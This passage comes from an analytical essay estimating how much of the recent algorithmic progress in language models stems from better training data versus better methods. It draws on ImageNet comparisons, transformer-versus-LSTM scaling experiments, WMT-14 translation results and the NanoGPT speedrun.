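Whitfill's argument about selection bias also applies here, and the unmeasured quality he describes can include the corpus. Laboratories with the largest training runs probably also had the best text, which would make progress look too slow, but selection bias can also make it look too fast. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho concedes that his 2024 study treated all laboratories as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

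### Why targeted data raises benchmark scores more than loss

Loss on WikiText is an average over every token in the test articles. Most of those tokens are ordinary prose, so adding thousands of solved algebra problems to a corpus will improve few of the predictions, and may slightly worsen the average if the problems replace prose. But the same problems are relevant to every question on an algebra benchmark. The scores of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 fit this pattern, with coding and mathematics improving after the developers added data for them while multiple-choice science did not.

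Developers can target loss too, as the Wikipedia experiment shows. But they can add Wikipedia only once, whereas they can collect new practice material for every new benchmark.

Changes in training data affect comparisons between old and new language models. In an essay, Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with the same training compute. Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. MMLU came out in September 2020, a few months after GPT-3, so only later developers could have chosen training data with it in mind. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from training on similar questions.

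In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of effect by comparing benchmarks on which a major laboratory had publicly reported results with benchmarks that no laboratory had reported. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, and it could easily be due to chance.

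The result is evidence against narrow tuning to particular tests, but much weaker evidence against broad targeting, because data that teaches programming would raise scores on both reported and unreported programming benchmarks. The study's unreported benchmarks include GSO-Bench, which tests software optimisation.

### The case that most progress is data

Ho says the best argument for the importance of data is one Beren Millidge made in August 2025. Millidge thinks that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress in recent language models comes from better data. He compares this progress to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, because models now train on material that closely resembles their tests.

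His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the gap to Qwen3's larger corpus, which contains much more synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering material. But the corpora differ in both size and quality, and training on more tokens requires more compute, so the example does not isolate the contribution of better data at equal compute.

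Millidge also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which perform well for their size after training on carefully selected and synthetic text, and to the large sums that laboratories pay for training data. This spending shows that laboratories value data, but not how much compute the data saves. He says his case is based on experience, without detailed evidence.

In Epoch AI's essay, Ho points out that efficiency gains of 10 times a year would compound to roughly a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. He finds it hard to see how the differences between their algorithms could explain so much. He also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than methods whose benefits depend on scale.

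Synthetic data and distillation could account for large apparent gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. As with distilled image networks, this 33-fold reduction leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so some of the apparent gain from better data comes from that earlier compute.

Ho is not fully convinced that data explains rapid algorithmic progress, because some studies still find such progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. In the 2025 benchmark study, the estimated rate is 6 times a year without distilled models and 5 times with them. But Ho and colleagues say that laboratories often do not disclose distillation and that many recent models were probably trained on synthetic data. Removing known distilled models also does not control for differences in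 data filtering or the choice of sources.

Ho's alternative explanation is that a few methods become more valuable at larger scales. In that case, growing compute budgets could produce large measured gains without new methods or better text. He cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues in which the transformer's advantage over an older network grew with training compute. He concludes that data and scale both matter, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

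Part of the disagreement is about classification. Better algorithms help produce synthetic data, so someone could reasonably count the benefits of that data as algorithmic progress. This would change the share of progress attributed to data without changing any prediction about how models perform.

Millidge's claim also differs from the 22,000-fold estimate in the period and measure it uses. It concerns the abilities that benchmarks test, over roughly the three years before August 2025. The 2024 study measures loss from 2012 to 2023, a period that includes the introduction of the transformer. He could be right about recent benchmark scores even if methods produced most of the earlier fall in loss.

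As a direct test, he proposes training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both a 2022 corpus and a 2025 corpus, using the same compute each time. He expects the corpus to account for most of the difference. Measuring both loss and benchmark scores for all four models would also show how much the answer depends on the metric.

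## What the gap between vision and language rates implies about data

The compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halves every 9 to 16 months, depending on the estimate. In language modelling, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, and estimates based on capability benchmarks often give a faster rate. If methods improve equally fast in both fields, the difference between the language and ImageNet rates should come from better text.

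### The data share as a formula

This inference needs four premises:

1. The ImageNet rate contains no gains from better data.
2. The language rate is the sum of gains from methods and gains from data, with both measured in logarithms.
3. Methods improve equally fast in both fields.
4. The two rates use comparable yardsticks.

A halving time of T months means a logarithmic rate of ln 2 / T per month. Under these premises, methods improve at the ImageNet rate in language modelling too, so

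total language rate = ln 2 / T_language

part due to methods = ln 2 / T_vision

The remainder is due to data. Dividing it by the total cancels ln 2 and leaves

data share = 1 − T_language / T_vision

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months for language models, a 2.69-fold gain each year. Hernandez and Brown measured a doubling time of 16 months on ImageNet, a 1.68-fold gain each year. If better text explained the whole difference, it would have to contribute a factor of 1.6 a year, which is 48% of the language rate on a logarithmic scale.

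The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. The 8.95-month column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate for vision, and the outermost columns use the ends of their 95% interval. The second row uses the benchmark-based estimate in Epoch AI's essay, a sixfold gain per year.

| Language halving time | Vision: 3.55 months | Vision: 8.95 months | Vision: 16 months | Vision: 25.4 months |
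|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months (loss) | −137% | 6% | 48% | 67% |
| 4.6 months (benchmarks) | −30% | 49% | 71% | 82% |

A negative share would mean that training text became less useful every year and slowed language models' progress. That is hard to believe when developers put so much work into filtering, so a negative result more likely means that the estimates are too noisy or that a premise is false.

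The formula's results vary too widely to show whether data matters a little or a lot. Changing the estimate of progress on photographs is enough on its own to move the data share from 6% to 48%. The language estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 50 times a year for the benchmark-based rate, which by itself puts the 71% anywhere between 25% and 87%. Combining the intervals for the two rates estimated by fitting equations (8.4 and 8.95 months) gives a 95% range for the data share of about −190% to 70%, assuming the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

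Even the sign of the 6% depends on which summary statistics are compared. The 6% comes from comparing the median of one set of bootstrap samples with the mean of another, while the point estimates, 8.68 months for language and 8.06 for images, give a data share of −8%. Ho and colleagues describe progress in language models as comparable to progress in other fields, including computer vision, and perhaps on the faster end.

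### Do methods improve equally fast in both fields?

The best reason to think so is that the two fields share many of their methods. Residual connections, which Hernandez and Brown credit for part of the 44-fold gain on ImageNet, are also in every block of a transformer. Ideas have also moved from language to vision. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer and kept it so close to the language version that they could reuse existing software almost unchanged. They based its sizes on those of BERT, an earlier language model.

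The same method can save different amounts of compute in vision and language. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for language modelling by a factor of 7.2, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it needed 2 to 4 times less compute than ResNets on images. The interval around the language estimate starts at 3.3, so the two savings could be closer than these figures suggest. The use of batch normalisation also differs between the fields. Hernandez and Brown report that it cut the operations needed to match the image network Inception by a factor of 14, but transformers use a different kind of normalisation.

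Hernandez and Brown suspected that heavily funded tasks would show similar rates of progress, though they were less confident about comparisons between images, language and games. Their figures for translation fit poorly with this. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. With ImageNet's 16-month halving time as the control, the formula would attribute 62% of that gain to better data. Yet the task, WMT-14, comes with its own training text, so better corpora can probably explain little of the gain, even if the two teams did not use exactly the same portion. The comparison involves only two systems, but it shows how easily the formula can attribute gains from better methods to better data.

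Mathematical software provides a cleaner test of the formula because solvers do not train on data. Ho and colleagues cite Koch and colleagues, who found that over about 20 years algorithms became 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, a closely related type of problem. If we applied the formula with linear programming as the control, we would attribute 44% of the progress on mixed-integer programs to better data. Evidently, a gap of this size between two neighbouring fields does not need a special explanation such as better data.

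Rates of progress vary even more in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Dorner, which found that the number of trials such programs need to reach a given performance halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the performance level. This measure differs from training compute, but the tasks were simulated games and physics problems, so nobody could have curated a better corpus for them.

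Differences in funding and research effort are another reason to expect vision and language to progress at different rates. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think this growth was probably important for sustaining algorithmic progress. These figures don't separate language from vision, but by 2020 Hernandez and Brown considered language modelling and game playing the areas attracting the most attention and investment. But more effort does not bring proportionally more progress. They cite research on computer chips showing that keeping up the same rate of improvement now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

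We can add this uncertainty to the formula. If methods improve *k* times as fast in language modelling as on ImageNet, then

data share = 1 − k × T_language / T_vision

With halving times of 8.4 and 16 months, the data share falls from 48% to 21% if *k* is 1.5 and to zero if *k* is 1.9. The 71% from the benchmark-based estimate is less sensitive to *k*, which would have to be about 3.5 to eliminate it. If language methods have advanced slowly since 2019, as Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3 suggests, *k* could be below one and the data share higher than the formula gives. The two rates alone are not enough to estimate *k*, because that would require knowing how much of the language rate comes from methods.

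### Are the yardsticks comparable?

ImageNet studies measure performance by accuracy and language studies by loss or benchmark scores, but this difference in units matters less than the level of performance, the period, the amount of compute and how researchers made the comparison. Both kinds of study convert performance into compute, and expressing the same performance in different units does not change how much compute a model needed to reach it.

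Ho and colleagues tried Hernandez and Brown's approach of fixing one level of performance on language models, using published results instead of retraining. They took the perplexity of three well-known models and tracked the compute behind later models that performed about as well:

| Language model to match | Halving time (months) | Data share against 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 14.9 | 7% |
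| GPT-2 | 5.9 | 63% |
| Gopher | 6.9 | 57% |

The last column, calculated from the formula, ranges from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds depending on which model is the target. Ho and colleagues do not rely on these halving times, because few later models had both a suitable perplexity and known training compute. The spread still suggests that using the same kind of comparison in both fields would not give a stable answer.

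The two ImageNet estimates cover the same test and largely the same period, but they use different methods of measurement. If we put their halving times, 8.95 and 16 months, into the formula as though they came from different fields, we get an apparent data share of 44%. Some of that share might be real, since Erdil and Besiroglu included models trained on extra images. But it is almost as large as the 48% for language against vision, so the choice of measurement method could explain nearly all of that result.

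A fairer comparison uses the fitted equations from both studies, since the 2024 language study adapted Erdil and Besiroglu's method and covers nearly the same years. It puts data's share of the language rate at 6%, or −8% with the point estimates. This share would be too low if the ImageNet rate includes some gains from better data, which it may. If better private image collections supplied a tenth of Erdil and Besiroglu's rate, the share would rise from 6% to 16%, and if they supplied a quarter, to 30%.

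So we have to choose between a control that holds data constant and one that matches the language study's method. Hernandez and Brown's result is the first kind, and Erdil and Besiroglu's comes closer to the second. An ImageNet-only version of the fit would do both, though its interval would probably be wide as well.

The two rates also cover different periods. Hernandez and Brown's series ends in May 2019, while the benchmark-based language rate rests largely on models released since then. If methods began improving faster in both fields after 2019, comparing these two rates would wrongly attribute that acceleration to better data.

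The vision and language rates were also measured at different compute scales. About 80% of the language models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. AlexNet, at 4.7 × 10^17 by Erdil and Besiroglu's count, is near the bottom of that range, and the record-setting networks that later matched it used less. Because some compute multipliers grow with scale, rates measured at such different scales could differ even if the methods were the same and the text never changed.

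Newer language models can also read more of an article before predicting its next word, which lowers their loss even if the training text is no better. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from this was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. If we treat this gain as part of the measured progress and remove it, the data share against Hernandez and Brown's rate falls from 48% to about 42% at the low end of the range and to below zero at the high end. Longer context is arguably an improvement in method, but the formula attributes any language gain beyond the ImageNet rate to data.

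A control taken from language modelling would avoid most of these mismatches. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit without transformers, which leaves mostly recurrent networks, and researchers usually trained those on the benchmark's own text. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, hardly longer than for the full set. However, the 95% interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is too wide to show that these older kinds of network improved at all. The result is therefore only weak evidence that better corpora contributed little.

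### Vision Transformers and the value of more images

The formula adds the gains from methods to the gains from data, which assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute on every training set. Vision Transformers are a clear counterexample, at least as Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained them.

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained a very large ResNet on three image collections. Dosovitskiy and colleagues later used the same three for their transformers. Both teams then fine-tuned their networks on ImageNet and measured top-1 accuracy there. In the table, ViT-B/16 is the smaller transformer and ViT-L/16 is the larger.

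| Images used before fine-tuning | ResNet-152x4 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.28 million | 81.3% | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 85.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT, 300 million | 87.5% | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger transformer is almost five points behind the ResNet and also behind the smaller transformer. After training on JFT, it is well ahead of the smaller transformer and nearly level with the ResNet. Fine-tuning it with larger images and averaged weights raised its accuracy to 87.8%, slightly above the ResNet's.

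The transformer also reached this accuracy with 680 TPU core-days of computing, against 9,900 for the ResNet. Not all of that 15-fold difference is due to the architecture, since the training schedules and optimisers differed too. To isolate the architecture, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and ResNets of several sizes on JFT in the same way. Their saving of 2 to 4 times comes from this comparison and is an average over five test sets. On ImageNet alone, their figures imply a saving of about 1.7 times at 80.7% accuracy and 2.1 times at about 87%.

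The reversal occurs because convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related. A Vision Transformer has to learn almost all of these from examples, which is a handicap with few images but matters less with many.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT, which varied the number of images while keeping their source fixed. With 9 million training images, ViT-B/32, a smaller transformer that needs less compute, did much worse than a ResNet-50, but it did better with 90 million or more. They added no extra regularisation for the small subsets, which put the transformer at a greater disadvantage than it would have had in a carefully tuned comparison.

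This makes it hard to divide the credit between data and methods. Going from ImageNet to JFT raised the ResNet's accuracy by 6.2 points and ViT-L/16's by 10.6. Crediting the images with 10.6 points includes a gain that the ResNet could not have achieved with them, while a figure of 6.2 omits part of the transformer's gain. The same problem arises if gains are measured as compute savings, even in logarithms, whenever the value of a method depends on the data.

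A fixed dataset can hide progress in methods that need more data. In 2020, a researcher limited to ImageNet could reasonably have concluded that transformers were a step backwards for images. If language methods have similarly come to depend on large corpora, the ImageNet rate understates how fast they improved, and the formula attributes the rest of their improvement to better text.

A rate of progress measured on ImageNet can also include gains that shrink or disappear with more data. Mixup, which blends training images, and batch normalisation both count as progress on ImageNet. But Kolesnikov and colleagues found that Mixup did not help when they trained on their large collections, probably because data was already abundant. They also replaced batch normalisation, which worked poorly for their large models and for transfer to new tasks.

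ImageNet probably hid less than the first Vision Transformer results suggested. Two months after the Vision Transformer paper, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained a transformer with as many parameters as ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone. It reached 83.1%, which is 5.2 points above the original ImageNet-only result and only about one point below the original network trained on JFT. Adding a teacher network raised accuracy to up to 85.2%. Better training methods had replaced most of the benefit of several hundred million photographs, at least for accuracy on ImageNet.

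The advantage of transformers at large scale has also become doubtful. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, argue that earlier studies often compared transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet. They trained a newer convolutional design called NFNet on JFT-4B, a version of JFT with about 4 billion images, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet:

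| Network | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The three transformers used JFT-3B, a slightly smaller dataset, and their training times are estimates for the newer TPUs. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that NFNets suit this hardware unusually well. A comparison in FLOP could therefore give a somewhat different result, but these results show no sign of a large advantage for transformers.

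*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports a similar result at a smaller scale. After pretraining on ImageNet-22K, its ConvNeXt networks matched or outperformed similarly sized Swin Transformers, a type of Vision Transformer.

NFNets performed well when trained only on ImageNet, reaching up to 86.8% accuracy, so researchers using no other data could have recognised the value of the design. It continued to work with thousands of times more images, which is good evidence that much of the progress made on a fixed dataset carries over to larger ones.

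Vision Transformers also cannot explain why Hernandez and Brown's rate is slower than the language rate, because Hernandez and Brown's series ended more than a year before the first Vision Transformer paper. The episode matters more as a warning about the formula, because the measured value of an important method depended for a time on the training set. It would have been a mistake to treat the method's gains as independent of those from more images.

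### Compute-augmenting progress and data efficiency

Vision and language also differ in the kind of progress they made, and this difference looks like evidence that text improved. The two fitted equations attribute most ImageNet progress to compute-augmenting methods but most language progress to data efficiency, where gains from cleaner text would appear.

In log units, effective data grew by about 0.90 a year in the language fit and 0.38 in the ImageNet fit. If methods also account for 0.38 of the growth in language, the remaining 0.52 comes from better text. Total effective compute in the language fit grew by 0.96 a year, so better text would account for 54% of that growth.

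This calculation fails because the two equations divide progress differently. The ImageNet equation separates compute from images, while the language equation separates parameters from tokens.

Suppose a new optimiser lets a model learn twice as much from each example. On ImageNet, the network then needs half as many passes over the same 1.28 million images. Its compute halves and its dataset stays the same size, so the optimiser would appear as compute-augmenting progress in Erdil and Besiroglu's fit. A language model that goes through its corpus once would instead need half as many tokens. Its parameter count stays the same, so the same optimiser would appear as data efficiency in the language fit.

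Hernandez and Brown's division is different again, because they use "data efficiency" to mean a reduction in passes. The table shows where several kinds of improvement would appear in each study, assuming language models make a single pass over their text.

| Improvement at equal performance | Hernandez and Brown | Erdil and Besiroglu | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller network, with fewer operations per example | Fewer operations per image | Compute-augmenting | Parameter efficiency |
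| Faster learning from each example | Data efficiency | Compute-augmenting | Data efficiency |
| Fewer different examples, with the same total compute | Not measured | Data-augmenting | Data efficiency |
| Cleaner or better-chosen examples | Excluded by the fixed images | Either yearly trend | Data efficiency |

Much of the contrast between vision and language could come from the second row. By Hernandez and Brown's definition, data efficiency accounted for 82% of the compute saved between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, close to the 87–89% in the language study, even though the networks were trained on the same photographs. The vision percentage varies a lot from one network to another, so the similarity is partly luck, but the 82% figure shows that measured data efficiency can be high without better data.

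The amount of compute also affects the balance. In Erdil and Besiroglu's results, compute-augmenting progress explains about 11 times as much of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as data-augmenting progress does, but only 4 times as much from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e, a very large Vision Transformer. Their equation keeps both yearly trends constant, so this shift comes from the growth of compute and training sets, not from a change in the kind of methods researchers invented. Language models trained with more compute than most image networks could show a different balance for the same reason.

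Comparing vision and language fairly would require fitting one equation to both, with separate terms for network size, the number of different examples and the number of passes over them. The equation would also need a measure of data quality.

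## Language-model experiments on one fixed corpus

Language researchers have also sometimes kept the training text fixed, which provides a control without generalizing from images to text. The evidence comes from a translation benchmark, a laboratory comparison of old and new methods, and a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

### Translation on a shared benchmark

WMT-14 is a set of paired sentences and test articles from a 2014 translation workshop. Hernandez and Brown took both of their translation figures from its English-to-French part. The 61-fold gain mentioned earlier compares the 2014 recurrent network Seq2Seq with the original transformer, which Google researchers designed for translation in 2017. The transformer also matched GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016, with 9 times less compute. Each figure divides the older system's compute by what the transformer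 had used when it drew level, which was 20% of the small version's training run for Seq2Seq and 68% of the large version's for GNMT:

Seq2Seq: 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

GNMT: 1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) = 9

The BLEU score in the table measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| System | Year | Sentence pairs in training set | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
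| Seq2Seq | 2014 | 12 million | 30.6 (one network), 34.8 (five averaged) |
| GNMT | 2016 | 36 million | 39.9 |
| Transformer, small | 2017 | 36 million | 38.1 |
| Transformer, large | 2017 | 36 million | 41.8 |

The comparison with GNMT nearly holds the text constant. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports a training set of 36 million sentence pairs, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports the same number for the transformer. Better text therefore cannot explain a ninefold gain in about nine months. The factor of nine is approximate, however, because Vaswani and colleagues evidently derived the transformer's two compute figures from training time instead of counting operations. Both figures imply the same speed of 9.5 trillion operations per second on each processor.

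Seq2Seq was trained on different text, a cleaned subset of 12 million sentence pairs with 348 million French words (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*). *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a subset with the same number of words, selected from 850 million because training on everything does not necessarily work best. The selection used news test sets from 2012 and 2013, so the chosen sentences probably suited the 2014 news test as well. If so, the difference in text quality favoured the older system.

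Seq2Seq's smaller training set can hardly explain the gain either. When the transformer matched Seq2Seq, it had processed about 500 million French tokens, or at most 17 million sentence pairs. That is less than half of the full set, and processing as many pairs from Seq2Seq's subset would have taken less than one and a half passes. Seq2Seq made 7.5 passes over that subset, or 90 million pairs. *Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2018) also reports a recurrent network that trained on only 12 million pairs and beat the small transformer by half a BLEU point.

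The estimate of Seq2Seq's compute is a bigger problem. Hernandez and Brown took their figure of 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP from an earlier OpenAI analysis. The usual approximation of six operations per parameter per word gives 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP for one network and 5.6 × 10^19 for the five that produced the best score. The gain would be 17-fold using the compute for one network and about 85-fold using the compute for all five.

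Even a 17-fold gain in three years means the compute needed halved about every nine months, nearly twice as fast as on ImageNet. In the data-share formula, this would make *k* about 1.8, almost enough to explain the gap between the loss-based language rate and Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet rate without any improvement in text. But this three-year period is not typical, because it ends with the transformer, which was an unusually large advance.

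### Replacing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared old and new methods by training their own models. They trained every model on the same corpus of web text, C4, with the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped in alternatives for one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

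| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

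The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, but multiplying the separate estimates of the savings gives 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one component from a modern model does extra damage because the other components were designed to work with it. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

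Anyone who combines the savings claimed in separate papers is therefore likely to attribute too much progress to methods and too little to data. The size of this error is less clear. For four changes made to transformers since 2017, the separate estimates multiply to a factor of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues measure a combined factor of 1.33 when they compare fitted curves, but 2.7 when they compare individual training runs.

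### A saving that grows with compute

The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a target loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a stricter target of 4.4. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning that the compute multiplier changes with the amount of compute used.

To describe it, Gundlach and colleagues trained each kind of model at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

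loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α, which determines how quickly extra compute lowers the rest of the loss, is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

compute multiplier ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

where C is now the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale. That was nearly true of the modern transformer and an early-style one (0.093 and 0.089), and the choice of optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

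A second scale-dependent gain comes from how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI initially advised favouring larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Chinchilla scaling increases both at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published equations that the older advice becomes less efficient relative to Chinchilla scaling as compute grows. They could not establish which advice most developers had followed.

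They then extended these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the saving | Compute multiplier | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by the older advice | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The last group includes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This factor comes from other studies. The total excludes gains from better data and tokenisers.

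### What remains for data

The estimate of 22,000-fold progress from fits to published models is 6.5 times larger than 3,360. In logarithms, the part left unexplained is

log 6.5 / log 22,000 = 19%

This 19% includes the effects of better text, better tokenisers and every method that Gundlach and colleagues left out, as well as the errors in both estimates. They cite rough figures from other studies of a 1.68-fold gain from tokenisers and at most a threefold gain from data, but consider both too uncertain to include. Together these gains could account for most of the 19%. A threefold gain from data alone would be 11% of the 22,000-fold total on a log scale.

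The comparison also mixes periods, since the 3,360-fold gain covers 2012 to 2023 and Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers 2014 to 2023. At their rate of one halving every eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, and 29% of it would be unexplained. Their median halving time implies a 7,400-fold gain over nine years, which would leave only 9% unexplained, but this still compares nine years of progress with eleven.

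Some readers took the gap as a measure of data's contribution. A coauthor of the paper replied in an online discussion that the team does not claim that data accounts for the gap, and certainly not that the gap explains broader improvements in capability. The team's compute multipliers are based on loss, and the coauthor noted that how loss relates to performance on practical tasks is poorly understood. Text chosen to raise benchmark scores might therefore barely affect either the 22,000 or the 3,360.

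### How far the extrapolation reaches

The two fits start at 10^16 FLOP. The largest transformer, with 29 million parameters, used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so 2023 budgets are almost five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The gap is wider for LSTMs, since the largest one used about 10^17 FLOP and matching a 2023 transformer would take more than 10^25 FLOP. The LSTM curve is therefore fitted to data spanning about one order of magnitude of compute and extrapolated over eight more.

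Even the 29-fold advantage seems to be partly extrapolated. By the published fit, an LSTM needs nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach the stricter target, several times the compute used to train the largest LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. Changing that difference by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to anything between 485 and 35,860. The low end would leave 38% of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, while at the high end methods would explain more than the entire gain. Keeping the coefficient A constant instead widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million, but also changes the losses that the experiments measured. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, which leaves 12% of the gain unexplained.

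A 25% change in the difference is only 0.0065 in the exponent, and published exponents for transformers vary by more than that. The paper cites values from 0.092 to 0.106 from one group and 0.154 from the Chinchilla study, which used different text and a different tokeniser. An LSTM trained on Chinchilla's text might also have had a higher exponent, so this variation does not show that the extrapolation is wrong. It does suggest that a method's value at large scale can depend on the corpus, in which case there is no single way to divide progress between methods and data.

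The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTMs could narrow the difference. But all the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably favour the transformer, which can access any earlier word directly.

One outside estimate falls within the extrapolated range. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues that the transformer's compute saving is 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP. The published fits give about 40 times for an early-style transformer if 10^19 is the LSTM's compute, and about 130 times if it is the transformer's. The agreement is reasonable, but it supports the extrapolation only part of the way to 10^22 FLOP.

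I find the direction of the result more convincing than its size. The transformer's advantage clearly grew within the experiments, but saying it reaches a factor of hundreds or thousands at 2023 budgets is close to guessing.

### Progress depends on the reference model

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only increases the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind at each larger scale. The rate is zero when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts model's advantage stays twofold.

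This could explain part of the gap between the ImageNet and language rates, which come from very different compute scales. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods for language models improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, which is slower than the 44-fold gain on ImageNet in seven years. If this estimate is right, methods for small language models did not improve faster than methods for small image networks, and the difference between the published rates comes from larger scales, better text, or both.

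### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest language-model equivalent to OpenAI's abandoned list of ImageNet records. Entrants train a small language model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its loss on held-out FineWeb text is 3.28 or lower. The fastest run on eight NVIDIA H100 processors wins. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, according to a copy of the contest's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

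In April 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, counted 77 records in the contest by 36 contributors since May 2024. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The following table adds 2025 times from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* and later times from *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), Wang (2026), and a July note on AI research agents (METR, 2026).

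| Date | Time | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | 32 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35 |

The average over the whole contest is misleading because early progress was much faster. In the first eight months, the record time halved about every two months, but METR found that most of the first 20 records applied or adapted existing techniques to an outdated starting recipe. The contestants were catching up with several years of published research. From January 2025 to June 2026, the record time fell 2.3-fold, which is a halving about every 14 months, or a 1.8-fold reduction a year.

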